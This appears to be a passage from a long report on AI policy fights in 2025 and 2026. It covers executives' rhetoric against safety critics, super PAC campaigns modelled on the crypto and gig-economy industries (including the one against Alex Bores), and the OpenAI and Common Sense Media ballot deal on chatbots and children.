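Build American AI could claim the same protection for its donor list that Encode could claim against OpenAI. But answering the main question about funding doesn't require the whole list. A sworn statement from the group's treasurer that OpenAI had never paid it, directly or through anyone else, would be enough to start with. OpenAI could release Lehane's messages itself.

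## How AI executives describe safety critics during legislative fights

Executives, investors and officials also attack critics in interviews and posts under their own names. Much of this is ordinary argument about whether a danger is real or a bill would help, but some of it is delegitimizing speech, which attacks an opponent's right to be heard instead of answering the argument.

### A test for delegitimizing speech

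Delegitimizing speech differs from hard disagreement in whether it answers the critic's claim and whether it attacks the critic's sanity, motives, loyalty or right to take part. An executive who says that a bill would flood the state with trivial incident reports gives its sponsors an argument to answer, even if he also calls the idea stupid. If he says only that the sponsors are hysterical, they can do little except deny it.

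Many statements both insult critics and answer their arguments, and judging them by the insult alone would be unfair. A charge about motives can also be true and worth knowing. Like an accusation of hidden funding, it is fair if the accuser has evidence and still answers the argument.

Some of the harshest descriptions of safety critics come from people who do not run a frontier AI company. They include Marc Andreessen, an investor; David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, technology investors who became White House advisers; and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to the frontier companies. Their statements are not evidence of how OpenAI, Google or Meta treats its critics.

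### Andreessen's manifesto and the charge of a cult

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, that it has no evolved drive to survive, and that those who expect it to kill everyone cannot say what would prove them wrong. He also wrote that concern about AI risk had become a cult, and compared it to earlier movements that expected the end of the world. That comparison might explain how a false belief spreads, but it cannot show that this one is false.

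In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names used by a long campaign against technology. He wrote that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but readers who favoured slowing AI might still have taken the accusation personally. *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (Jones, 2023) mocked the manifesto as a "hallucination". *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reported that Andreessen posted angrily about the "doomer" movement when OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman that November.

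Neither text was about a particular bill, but Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047 the following year and later helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future. So one of the main opponents of AI regulation was using this language before the largest fights began. People were still making the cult accusation in September 2026, when it spread on X after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

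### The "doomer" label

"Doomer" began as internet slang for someone with a bleak view of the future, and some people who fear an AI catastrophe cheerfully call themselves doomers. During a legislative fight, the word makes very different positions sound alike. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, while Encode helped write a law that mainly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents. A legislator could support that law while thinking catastrophe is very unlikely.

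In April 2026, when OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to limit AI companies' liability, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described two extremes in the AI debate to the San Francisco Standard. He said one expected everyone to live in beachside homes, while the other, "the doomers", had "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity" (Angelo 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). The second description is about the critics' temperament, and it isn't accurate, because someone who fears that a company will lose control of an AI system is making a claim about machines and engineering, and can still think well of people. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

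By September 2026, AI company leaders who raised safety concerns were being dismissed too. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the worries "made up", according to Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. The split, which Gonzalez (2026) describes in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, came when experts feared that the chance to pass federal rules would soon disappear as the midterm elections approached. Huang had a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown, since it could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

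Several of Huang's statements pass the test of answering the critic's claim. Asked about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, he objected that the figure had no basis in research. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) notes that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess". But Huang had just told CBS that there was a "0% chance" the world would end in 2030, and he cited no research for that estimate.

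In the CBS interview he also said that the people "stirring fear across America" must have "ulterior reasons", though he admitted he did not know their motives. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported that he then suggested a possible motive, that AI leaders wanted governments to relieve them of existing laws. OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability bill gives that suspicion some basis. The suspicion fits Anthropic's Dario Amodei less well, because he was proposing that independent evaluators check the companies' work.

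Huang said in the same interview that concerns about AI safety were legitimate and that companies should put engineers to work on them. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia was also trying to prevent further breaches by AI agents. So he and many of the people he calls doomers agree that there is a safety problem but disagree about how large it is and whether it needs new laws.

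### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain, is a real danger because a large company can often afford to comply with a strict rule that would ruin a small competitor. When such a company supports a bill, legislators have good reason to read it closely.

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture in AI politics came about two weeks after California's SB 53 became law. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (quoted in Pietsch,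 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Sacks did not address Clark's reasons for being afraid, but he made two checkable claims. He said Anthropic had caused the wave of state bills, which gives little credit to the legislators who wrote them or to groups such as Encode. He also said the bills damaged startups. SB 53 is a poor example, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His point is stronger for the state laws taken together, since a small company may struggle to follow many different laws even if each one is mild.

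The word "fear-mongering" also implies that Clark and his colleagues do not believe their own warnings. That is hard to accept, because in 2016, about five years before he helped found Anthropic, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early technical paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. He could be sincere and still favour rules that happen to suit his company.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei published a rebuttal a week later, aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance's views on AI, and that Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and investor, also defended the company.

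Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar charge in November 2025. Anthropic had reported that Chinese state hackers used its model Claude in a largely automated spying campaign, and Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation. LeCun told Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and called the studies behind the alarm dubious. LeCun has often given detailed technical reasons for doubting that current AI methods will produce dangerous superintelligence, but he didn't tell Murphy what was wrong with the hacking report. If he had, the senator could have asked Anthropic about it.

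Competitors accuse Anthropic of wanting power as well as favourable rules. Huang suggested that Amodei thought only Anthropic could build AI safely and so wanted to control the industry. Amodei called this an outrageous lie in a podcast interview on 30 July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story rested on fear and "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". The memo was mostly about winning customers and did not concern a bill. Platformer reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the memo was harmful because caricaturing a rival "encourages tribalism" when the companies need to cooperate on safety.

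### Claims that critics help China

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, it announced that it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" and "those who support that agenda". Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, wrote that without the right policies the country risked "ceding the future of AI". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quoted both in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz*.

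McCune's sentence is a prediction about policy, so opponents can reply that a reporting requirement costs a large developer very little, or that export controls on chips matter far more. The super PAC's wording is worse because the group describes its opponents as supporters of an agenda that includes Chinese superiority, which almost none of them want. Its two leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, also told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" was trying to prevent American workers from benefiting from AI. They attacked the other side's loyalty by calling this its purpose, when they could have argued that regulation would have that effect.

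The safety side uses China in arguments too. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He was criticising a particular trade, so chip sellers could answer him on the facts, but Huang could fairly have found the comparison insulting.

### Blaming critics for violence

On 10 April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20. Federal officials alleged that he was carrying a document in which he described a plan to kill Altman and warned of humanity's "impending extinction".

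Two days later Krishnan, the White House adviser, wrote that "the doomers" needed to look seriously at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). He also called the attack the "logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (he misquoted the title), a book by the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Lehane was milder, saying of some of the public conversation about AI that "thoughts and ideas" have "consequences", but he criticised "the doomers" in the same interview.

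Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, thinks that writers are not morally responsible for violence they neither support nor mean to encourage, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. But he considers it legitimate to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, since the answer could help careful people choose their words. Krishnan's word "incite" suggests blame as well as cause. In American law, incitement means speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, and a book forecasting extinction falls far short of that definition.

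Some evidence supports the causal claim. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama told reporters making a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, according to Tech Policy Press. The outlet published an argument that less apocalyptic rhetoric could reduce such violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises the safety movement, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence.

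The evidence against the protest groups themselves is weaker. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server in two years, none with an explicit call to violence. On a forum run by Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies' offices, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told it would, and he stopped posting there.

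An earlier case gives stronger grounds for criticizing Stop AI. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed him that year and remains committed to nonviolence. An executive who raised this case would be criticizing one group for something specific, which the group could answer, whereas Krishnan accused a whole school of thought.

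The political website Garry's List made the clearest attack on critics' right to take part. It argued that officials gave the fringe credibility by treating the claim that AI will kill everyone as "worthy of hearings", and accused politicians of citing extinction risk "to justify a regulatory land grab". The website was using one man's alleged crime as a reason for legislators not to listen to peaceful people who share his fear. Refusing to listen could also make violence more likely. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring such concerns feeds resentment and recommended engaging with the groups.

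The argument that warnings of extinction helped to incite the attack would also apply to warnings from the companies' own leaders. Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their warnings reached far more people than PauseAI's did.

Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, gave a better answer than either side's accusations. He called the attacks horrifying and said the safety community was not to blame. But he accepted that people can mistake arguments about very high stakes for permission to act violently, and said preventing this had to be an "active, ongoing effort".

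### The case for the executives

Executives who complain about alarmism have had good reason to be afraid. By July 2026, violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to security incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026). An executive who speaks harshly a few days after someone firebombs a colleague's home deserves some leniency.

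Some well-known predictions have also failed. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still short of radiologists long after that. Huang said of doomers that "their track record is horrible", a rude claim but one that people can check. Lehane made the same point about extreme forecasts. Angelo found some support for Lehane's view in a February 2026 survey of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations.

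That survey covers conditions early in the year, so it cannot settle forecasts about later conditions. The boldest job forecasts also did not come mainly from advocacy groups. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman had expected it to automate most office tasks within 18 months. A failed forecast about radiologists is also weak evidence about extinction, since nobody would be alive to report that an extinction forecast had come true.

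Warnings about AI can do harm even when they are sincere. Huang worried that young people would skip college because they expected AI to take their jobs. Skipping college would seriously harm them if the danger is small. But staying silent about a large danger could do more harm, so the argument depends on how large the danger is.

Critics can be just as harsh. thezvi accused OpenAI of "paranoia" and called its restructuring "one of the greatest thefts in human history". The theft charge is extreme, but he supported it by citing the control and financial stake he thought the nonprofit would lose. The paranoia remark fails the same test as Krishnan's posts. The effects may differ, though, because OpenAI has lobbyists who can explain its position in person, while a three-person nonprofit might lose its only meeting with a legislator who has come to think of it as a cult.

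Some of the same executives have also treated critics with respect. Jason Kwon, who publicly questioned Encode's motives, noted that OpenAI had told its employees they could sign a petition supporting SB 1047, a bill the company opposed. On the day of the attack on his home, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that he welcomed good-faith criticism. In the same post, he called a critical New Yorker article about him "incendiary".

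Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found Altman's call for calm unconvincing because OpenAI had fought so many attempts to regulate it. But a company can oppose a bill and still respect its supporters by addressing the bill itself when it answers them. OpenAI partly did this with SB 53 when it sent comments on the text, though Encode thought the proposals would have gutted the law.

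### How personal attacks affect belief

An experiment from outside AI politics suggests that attacking a speaker can make people doubt the speaker's claims. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), Barnes and colleagues showed scientific claims to 439 college students, and then to 199 other adults, pairing each claim with an attack on the evidence, the scientist, or both. Attacking the scientist could reduce belief in a claim as much as attacking the evidence did, and alleging a conflict of interest could reduce it as much as alleging fraud.

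If that result carries over to AI policy, the charge of regulatory capture is powerful because it alleges a conflict of interest. The experiment did not test labels such as "doomer". Its participants also read about scientists they did not know and could not question, whereas legislators can call a critic to a hearing and judge the argument for themselves.

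## Campaign methods taken from the gig-economy and crypto industries

AI companies and political groups have borrowed two campaign methods from the gig-economy and cryptocurrency industries, in some cases with the same staff. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other gig companies, which offer people work one job at a time through an app, wrote their own employment law and persuaded California's voters to pass it. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily against a few politicians, partly to warn others. Such ballot measures and election campaigns cost millions of dollars, and they put pressure on the legislators whose votes advocacy groups need to pass a bill.

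### Proposition 22

By the start of 2020, the gig companies' critics had won in court and in the legislature. California's Supreme Court had ruled in *Dynamex* in 2018 that companies could rarely treat their workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid sick leave. Legislators then wrote the ruling into a law, AB 5. They later exempted fine artists, foresters and translators but not gig workers, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Uber and Lyft kept treating their drivers as contractors. In May 2020 the state's attorney general and several cities sued them, and that October an appeals court upheld an order that they comply.

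The companies could already use a ballot measure to get around both the law and the order. In California, anyone who gathers enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to voters. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies paid for Proposition 22, which classified their drivers as contractors but gave them some benefits, including minimum earnings for time spent on a job.

The campaign for the measure spent $189 million, making it the state's most expensive ballot measure up to that time, according to Capital & Main's *Uber and Lyft's Proposition 22 Spent Big, Won Big* (2020). Nicole Moore, who organised drivers against it, said her side was outspent 20 to 1, although campaign filings suggest the ratio was closer to 10 to 1. The measure passed with about 59% of the vote.

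Much of the campaign's credibility came from people outside the industry. The president of the NAACP's Los Angeles branch signed the argument in favour of the measure in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, and that argument claimed the support of more than 100 organisations. Alice Huffman, president of the California NAACP, appeared in ads and wrote opinion articles for Black newspapers that defended the measure as good for racial justice. Uber sent its customers an email featuring her, titled "Why communities of color support Prop 22".

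The campaign was also paying Huffman as a consultant. Her endorsements did not mention the $85,000 she had received by early October, according to Sludge's *How Uber and Lyft Are Buying Labor Laws* (2020). KQED's *California NAACP President Aids Corporate Prop Campaigns* reported that her firm received more than $1.2 million that year from ballot campaigns she or her chapter had endorsed. She may have believed everything she wrote, but voters saw a civil rights leader's judgement without learning that one side was paying her, and drivers who opposed the measure had to argue with her as well as with Uber.

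Some of the publicity was deceptive. A mailer titled "Feel the Bern, Progressive Voter Guide" used Senator Bernie Sanders's slogan to recommend a yes vote, although Sanders opposed the measure. He called the mailer a lie and asked Uber and Lyft to denounce it, according to The Hill's *Democrats accuse tech companies of deceitful tactics* (2020).

In 2021 a county judge held that Proposition 22 violated the state constitution. An appeals court reversed most of that decision in 2023 but struck out a clause that restricted new laws on drivers' collective bargaining. The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024. Legislators could amend it only by a seven-eighths majority, and only in ways consistent with its purpose. With that clause gone, legislators passed a law in 2025 that let drivers unionise, as part of a deal that also lowered Uber's and Lyft's insurance requirements.

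The companies could fairly say that voters had decided the question, and that many drivers wanted to keep choosing their own hours. But advocacy groups lost more than they would have in an ordinary legislative defeat, after which they could have tried again the next year with a simple majority. Following Proposition 22, they needed seven-eighths of the legislature or enough money for their own ballot campaign.

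### Withdrawing a measure in return for a deal

A company can also benefit from a ballot measure that never goes to a vote. Since 2014 California has let sponsors withdraw a measure that has qualified for the ballot, up to about four months before the election. In 2018 soft-drink companies qualified a measure that would have made it harder for cities to raise any local tax. They withdrew it after legislators agreed to ban new local soda taxes until 2031. Many of those legislators disliked the ban but were more afraid of the measure.

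When a sponsor threatens a ballot measure, legislators judge a bill against that measure rather than against present law. Voters might pass the measure, and legislators might never be able to amend it. The sponsor can make the threat for the price of gathering signatures, usually a few million dollars, while its opponents have to plan for a campaign that could cost many times more. Health groups that favoured soda taxes had little to offer in that negotiation.

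Uber and Lyft struck a similar bargain in Massachusetts. In June 2024 they settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, agreeing to pay $175 million and guarantee drivers minimum pay, and dropped their support for a ballot measure on drivers' status.

Critics of an industry can also threaten a ballot measure if they have a rich enough supporter. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, withdrew a strict data-privacy measure in 2018 once California's legislators passed a privacy law. The rival measures on chatbots and children from OpenAI and Common Sense Media are the clearest use of this tactic in AI politics so far.

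### Fairshake and Katie Porter

Fairshake is a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies and their investors. In the 2024 elections, it sought lighter rules for the industry, which federal regulators thought should follow the laws that govern stocks and bonds. The industry spent more than $130 million on those elections, according to White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*.

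Fairshake's best-known target was Katie Porter, a Democratic member of the House running for the Senate in California. It spent $10,044,813 against her in the March primary, according to Follow the Crypto's *California Senate election*. The Los Angeles Times' *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary* (2024) reports that Porter had done little about cryptocurrency, though she had signed a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the industry, that questioned payments to crypto-mining businesses in Texas. It also reports that Stand With Crypto, an industry advocacy group, gave her an F, partly for a vote in a committee she did not belong to.

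The ads called Porter a fake, an actor and a hypocrite. The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics* noted that the ads did not mention blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrency. But Fairshake also sent cryptocurrency owners digital ads about what it called her "hostility toward the technology", Axios reported shortly before the vote.

Porter finished a distant third, and Fairshake boasted that her alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress". How much its ads contributed is unclear. In California's primary, the top two candidates advance regardless of party. The leading Democrat, Adam Schiff, had spent heavily to help a Republican finish second because he expected to beat the Republican easily in November. Dennis Kelleher, who runs a financial watchdog group critical of the industry, was "extremely skeptical" that the crypto ads had any effect. A spokesman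 for a group that backed Porter thought they had probably contributed a lot, and she did finish below her polling.

The ads could deter other politicians even if that argument was never settled. A senator watching the race could not be sure the ads had failed, and knew the industry could spend $10 million against anyone who annoyed it. The ads were about Porter's character, but other politicians knew who had paid for them and why. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians lost little support by giving way to the industry.

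Fairshake also rewarded allies in both parties. It spent about $20 million to help two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, win Senate seats, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*. Its largest effort, which cost $40 million, helped the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown's successor as chairman, Tim Scott, later said that the industry "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate".

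In 2025 Congress passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Fear of Fairshake probably helped. But Republicans also controlled both houses, and President Trump had campaigned as a supporter of the industry, so it is hard to tell how much the spending contributed.

### Lehane, Vlasto and Moffatt

Chris Lehane worked in the Clinton White House and became known as a specialist in political crises. In 2015 he joined Airbnb, which was fighting a San Francisco ballot measure that would have limited short-term rentals. Airbnb spent about $8 million and defeated it, and Lehane then announced plans to organise its hosts into clubs in 100 cities. He was still at Airbnb during the campaign for Proposition 22, but nothing public shows that he worked on it. He later helped establish Fairshake and joined the board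 of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. When Coinbase employees doubted that crypto owners voted as a bloc, he told them they would invent one, according to White. He joined OpenAI in 2024.

Josh Vlasto, a former aide to New York governor Andrew Cuomo, remained Fairshake's spokesman after he and Zac Moffatt took charge of Leading the Future in 2025. Moffatt had been digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and co-founded Targeted Victory. Logan Dobson, a vice president at the firm, ran Stand With Crypto, the group that graded Porter.

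Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, has sent candidates a questionnaire similar to Stand With Crypto's. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that the group's executive director and president both used to work for Targeted Victory.

Leading the Future openly imitated Fairshake. When the group launched, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it hoped to match Fairshake's success. Like Fairshake, it announced a very large budget early, set up separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and promised to oppose politicians who got in its way.

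A shared plan between the two industries is harder to show. White found that crypto and AI super PACs had both spent money in 15 races, for a total of $26.5 million. In seven of them, the Republican arms of Fairshake and Leading the Future backed the same candidate. In Illinois's 2nd District, AI money went to supporting one candidate and crypto money to attacking that candidate's opponent. White thinks the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, given the shared staff.

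It is reasonable to guess that the crypto and AI super PACs planned together, which would be legal. But they would often choose the same candidates without planning together, because they share backers and advisers and both prefer probable winners. Andreessen Horowitz, a major funder of Fairshake, and its founders also provide much of the AI network's funding. Emails or shared budgets could be stronger evidence of joint planning, but they would be evidence about the super PACs, not OpenAI, which denies directing Leading the Future.

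### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main example. Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, had sponsored the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for the open House seat in Manhattan's 12th District, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins.

The super PAC Leading the Future often attacked Bores on a subject other than AI policy, a tactic Fairshake had used against Porter. Its ads criticised his past work at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement, even though Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale supported the super PAC.

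But unlike Porter, who had no rival crypto network to defend her, Bores had the Anthropic-backed Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, of which only about $8 million was against him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total because it includes other super PACs that favour AI safety rules.

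Bores lost on 23 June 2026, finishing second of eight candidates behind Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won 39% of the vote. The result is weak evidence about the power of attack ads, because more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Lasher was also the favourite. West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"* (2026) reported that most of the Democratic establishment backed Lasher, while Bores had strong union support. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million to help Lasher.

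The policy result was poor for Leading the Future. The super PAC had spent $8 million to keep one supporter of the RAISE Act out of Congress, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the act and also supported a pause in building data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" interested in the race that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". By October he was calling for aggressive federal regulation.

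### Whether it frightened other legislators

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". He said Leading the Future was signaling that anyone who led a push for AI rules without the industry's input would become a target. Lasher had co-sponsored the bill, but the group did not attack him, so his victory does not disprove Kovacevich's account. A cautious legislator could conclude that it was safe to vote for an AI bill but risky to be its best-known sponsor. That would hurt advocacy groups such as Encode, which need someone to introduce their bills and defend them in committee.

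Public First's money reduced that risk because, unlike Porter, a legislator whom Leading the Future attacked could now hope for a larger sum in support. But the money came from one side of the industry, so legislators who relied on it had a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

The attacks made Bores much better known. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in telling the story that way, and Public First's ads must have helped too. But Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate Bores's defeat. When asked about the result, its co-founder Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Bot Mutiny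 reported that Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The effect on the wider public was probably smaller. A Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg found that AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue, but still ranked 29th of 39. Later in the year, people had stronger reasons to think about AI than a Manhattan primary, including new data centres near their homes and accidents involving AI agents.

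Some politicians were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state Senate. He won his contest in June and promised to keep working on AI. Illinois legislators passed an AI safety bill around the same time. Leading the Future itself eventually endorsed the RAISE Act.

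The group's donations had dried up by October, and a spokesman quoted by Hashim and Irwin said Ron Conway, one of its first backers, regretted donating. The group had also spent $200,000 to help re-elect Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Supporting him weakened its threat to punish politicians who back AI regulation.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not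 working.

Democrats also won control of Congress in November. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centres helped them, but Graham might have lost even without any AI money. Most of the Republicans backed by Public First's network lost as well. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who they knew had AI super PAC backing. That may exaggerate the effect, because a rival super PAC commissioned the poll and many voters never learn who paid for an ad.

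Fairshake also did poorly in November. It boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that much of the industry's leverage came from legislators' fear, which is now harder to maintain.

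Leading the Future could still have deterred some legislators from sponsoring AI bills in 2026. Those legislators had no reason to announce it, and nobody has published a systematic survey of legislators or their staff. The bills that legislators introduce in 2027 will be better evidence of this than the election results. The group still has just over $20 million, and Hashim expects it to return with a more partisan plan for 2028.

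## The OpenAI and Common Sense Media deal on chatbots and children

In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media stopped promoting rival California ballot measures on chatbots and children and agreed on a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The sponsors halted it before a vote, after other child-safety groups objected. Legislators then used its framework for a bill, SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed that September as Adam's Law. The law is much stricter than OpenAI's first proposal and stricter in some ways than the joint measure, but it lacks the ban that Common Sense Media originally wanted.

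### Compromise and co-optation

In a negotiated deal between a company and an advocacy group, the group can offer credibility and an end to its campaign. In return, the company can offer money, support for a rule or an end to its lobbying.

A deal like this may be a fair compromise, or it may be co-optation, in which a company weakens its opposition by giving opponents money, access or status. The two look much the same on the day of the announcement. To tell them apart, one can compare what each side gave up with what it first asked for, and check whether the negotiators left out groups with the same interests, whether outsiders can see the terms and the money, and whether the advocate can still criticise the company. The advocate's sincerity is weak evidence of a fair compromise, because a company can co-opt people who believe they got a good deal.

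### The two bills of 2025

Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm and having sexually explicit conversations with a child. The test was strict because it depended on what a chatbot could do, regardless of the company's precautions. State senators had already narrowed the bill by removing several provisions that opponents disliked, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

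Lobbyists for OpenAI and the large technology trade groups opposed the bill anyway, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, writing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He had a point, because no developer can be sure that a language model will never say something harmful. But Common Sense Media would not have minded a ban much, since it thinks companion chatbots are unsafe for anyone under 18. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, the group blamed the industry for the veto and promised to try again in 2026.

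The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was angry with OpenAI in particular. Less than a day after the veto, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, and her office issued a statement connecting the two. The connection was a little unfair, because AB 1064 was about minors and Altman's plan was for adults, though the plan did depend on OpenAI being able to tell adults from minors.

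Newsom signed the other bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243. Besides requiring a suicide protocol, it let people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. If a company knew that a user was a minor, it also had to remind them every three hours that they were talking to a machine and should take a break. A company that didn't know a user's age had no such duty, so it had little reason to find out. Legislative staff concluded in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) that the law's definition of companion chatbots can include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as products sold as virtual friends.

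### The rival ballot measures

A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. The measure would also have banned students' smartphones in schools and required the state to identify AI products that posed an "unacceptable" risk to children.

OpenAI responded in December with a measure that largely repeated SB 243, including the suicide protocol and the three-hour reminders. CalMatters reported that each measure had a clause under which the one with more votes would prevail. OpenAI could have defeated the stricter measure by winning more votes for one that changed little. Critics called this manipulative. OpenAI could fairly answer that it was backing an approach the governor had just signed into law, and that its opponent's measure had the same clause.

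### What the joint measure contained

The two sides announced their agreement on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the measure's author and OpenAI as a supporter. Developers would have had to:

- use age assurance, meaning technology that estimates or checks a user's age, and apply protective settings to anyone under 18
- stop chatbots from creating emotional dependence, simulating romance with children or making them think they were talking to a person
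- stop targeting advertising at children, and stop selling or sharing their data without a parent's consent
- give parents controls, and alert them if a child showed signs of self-harm
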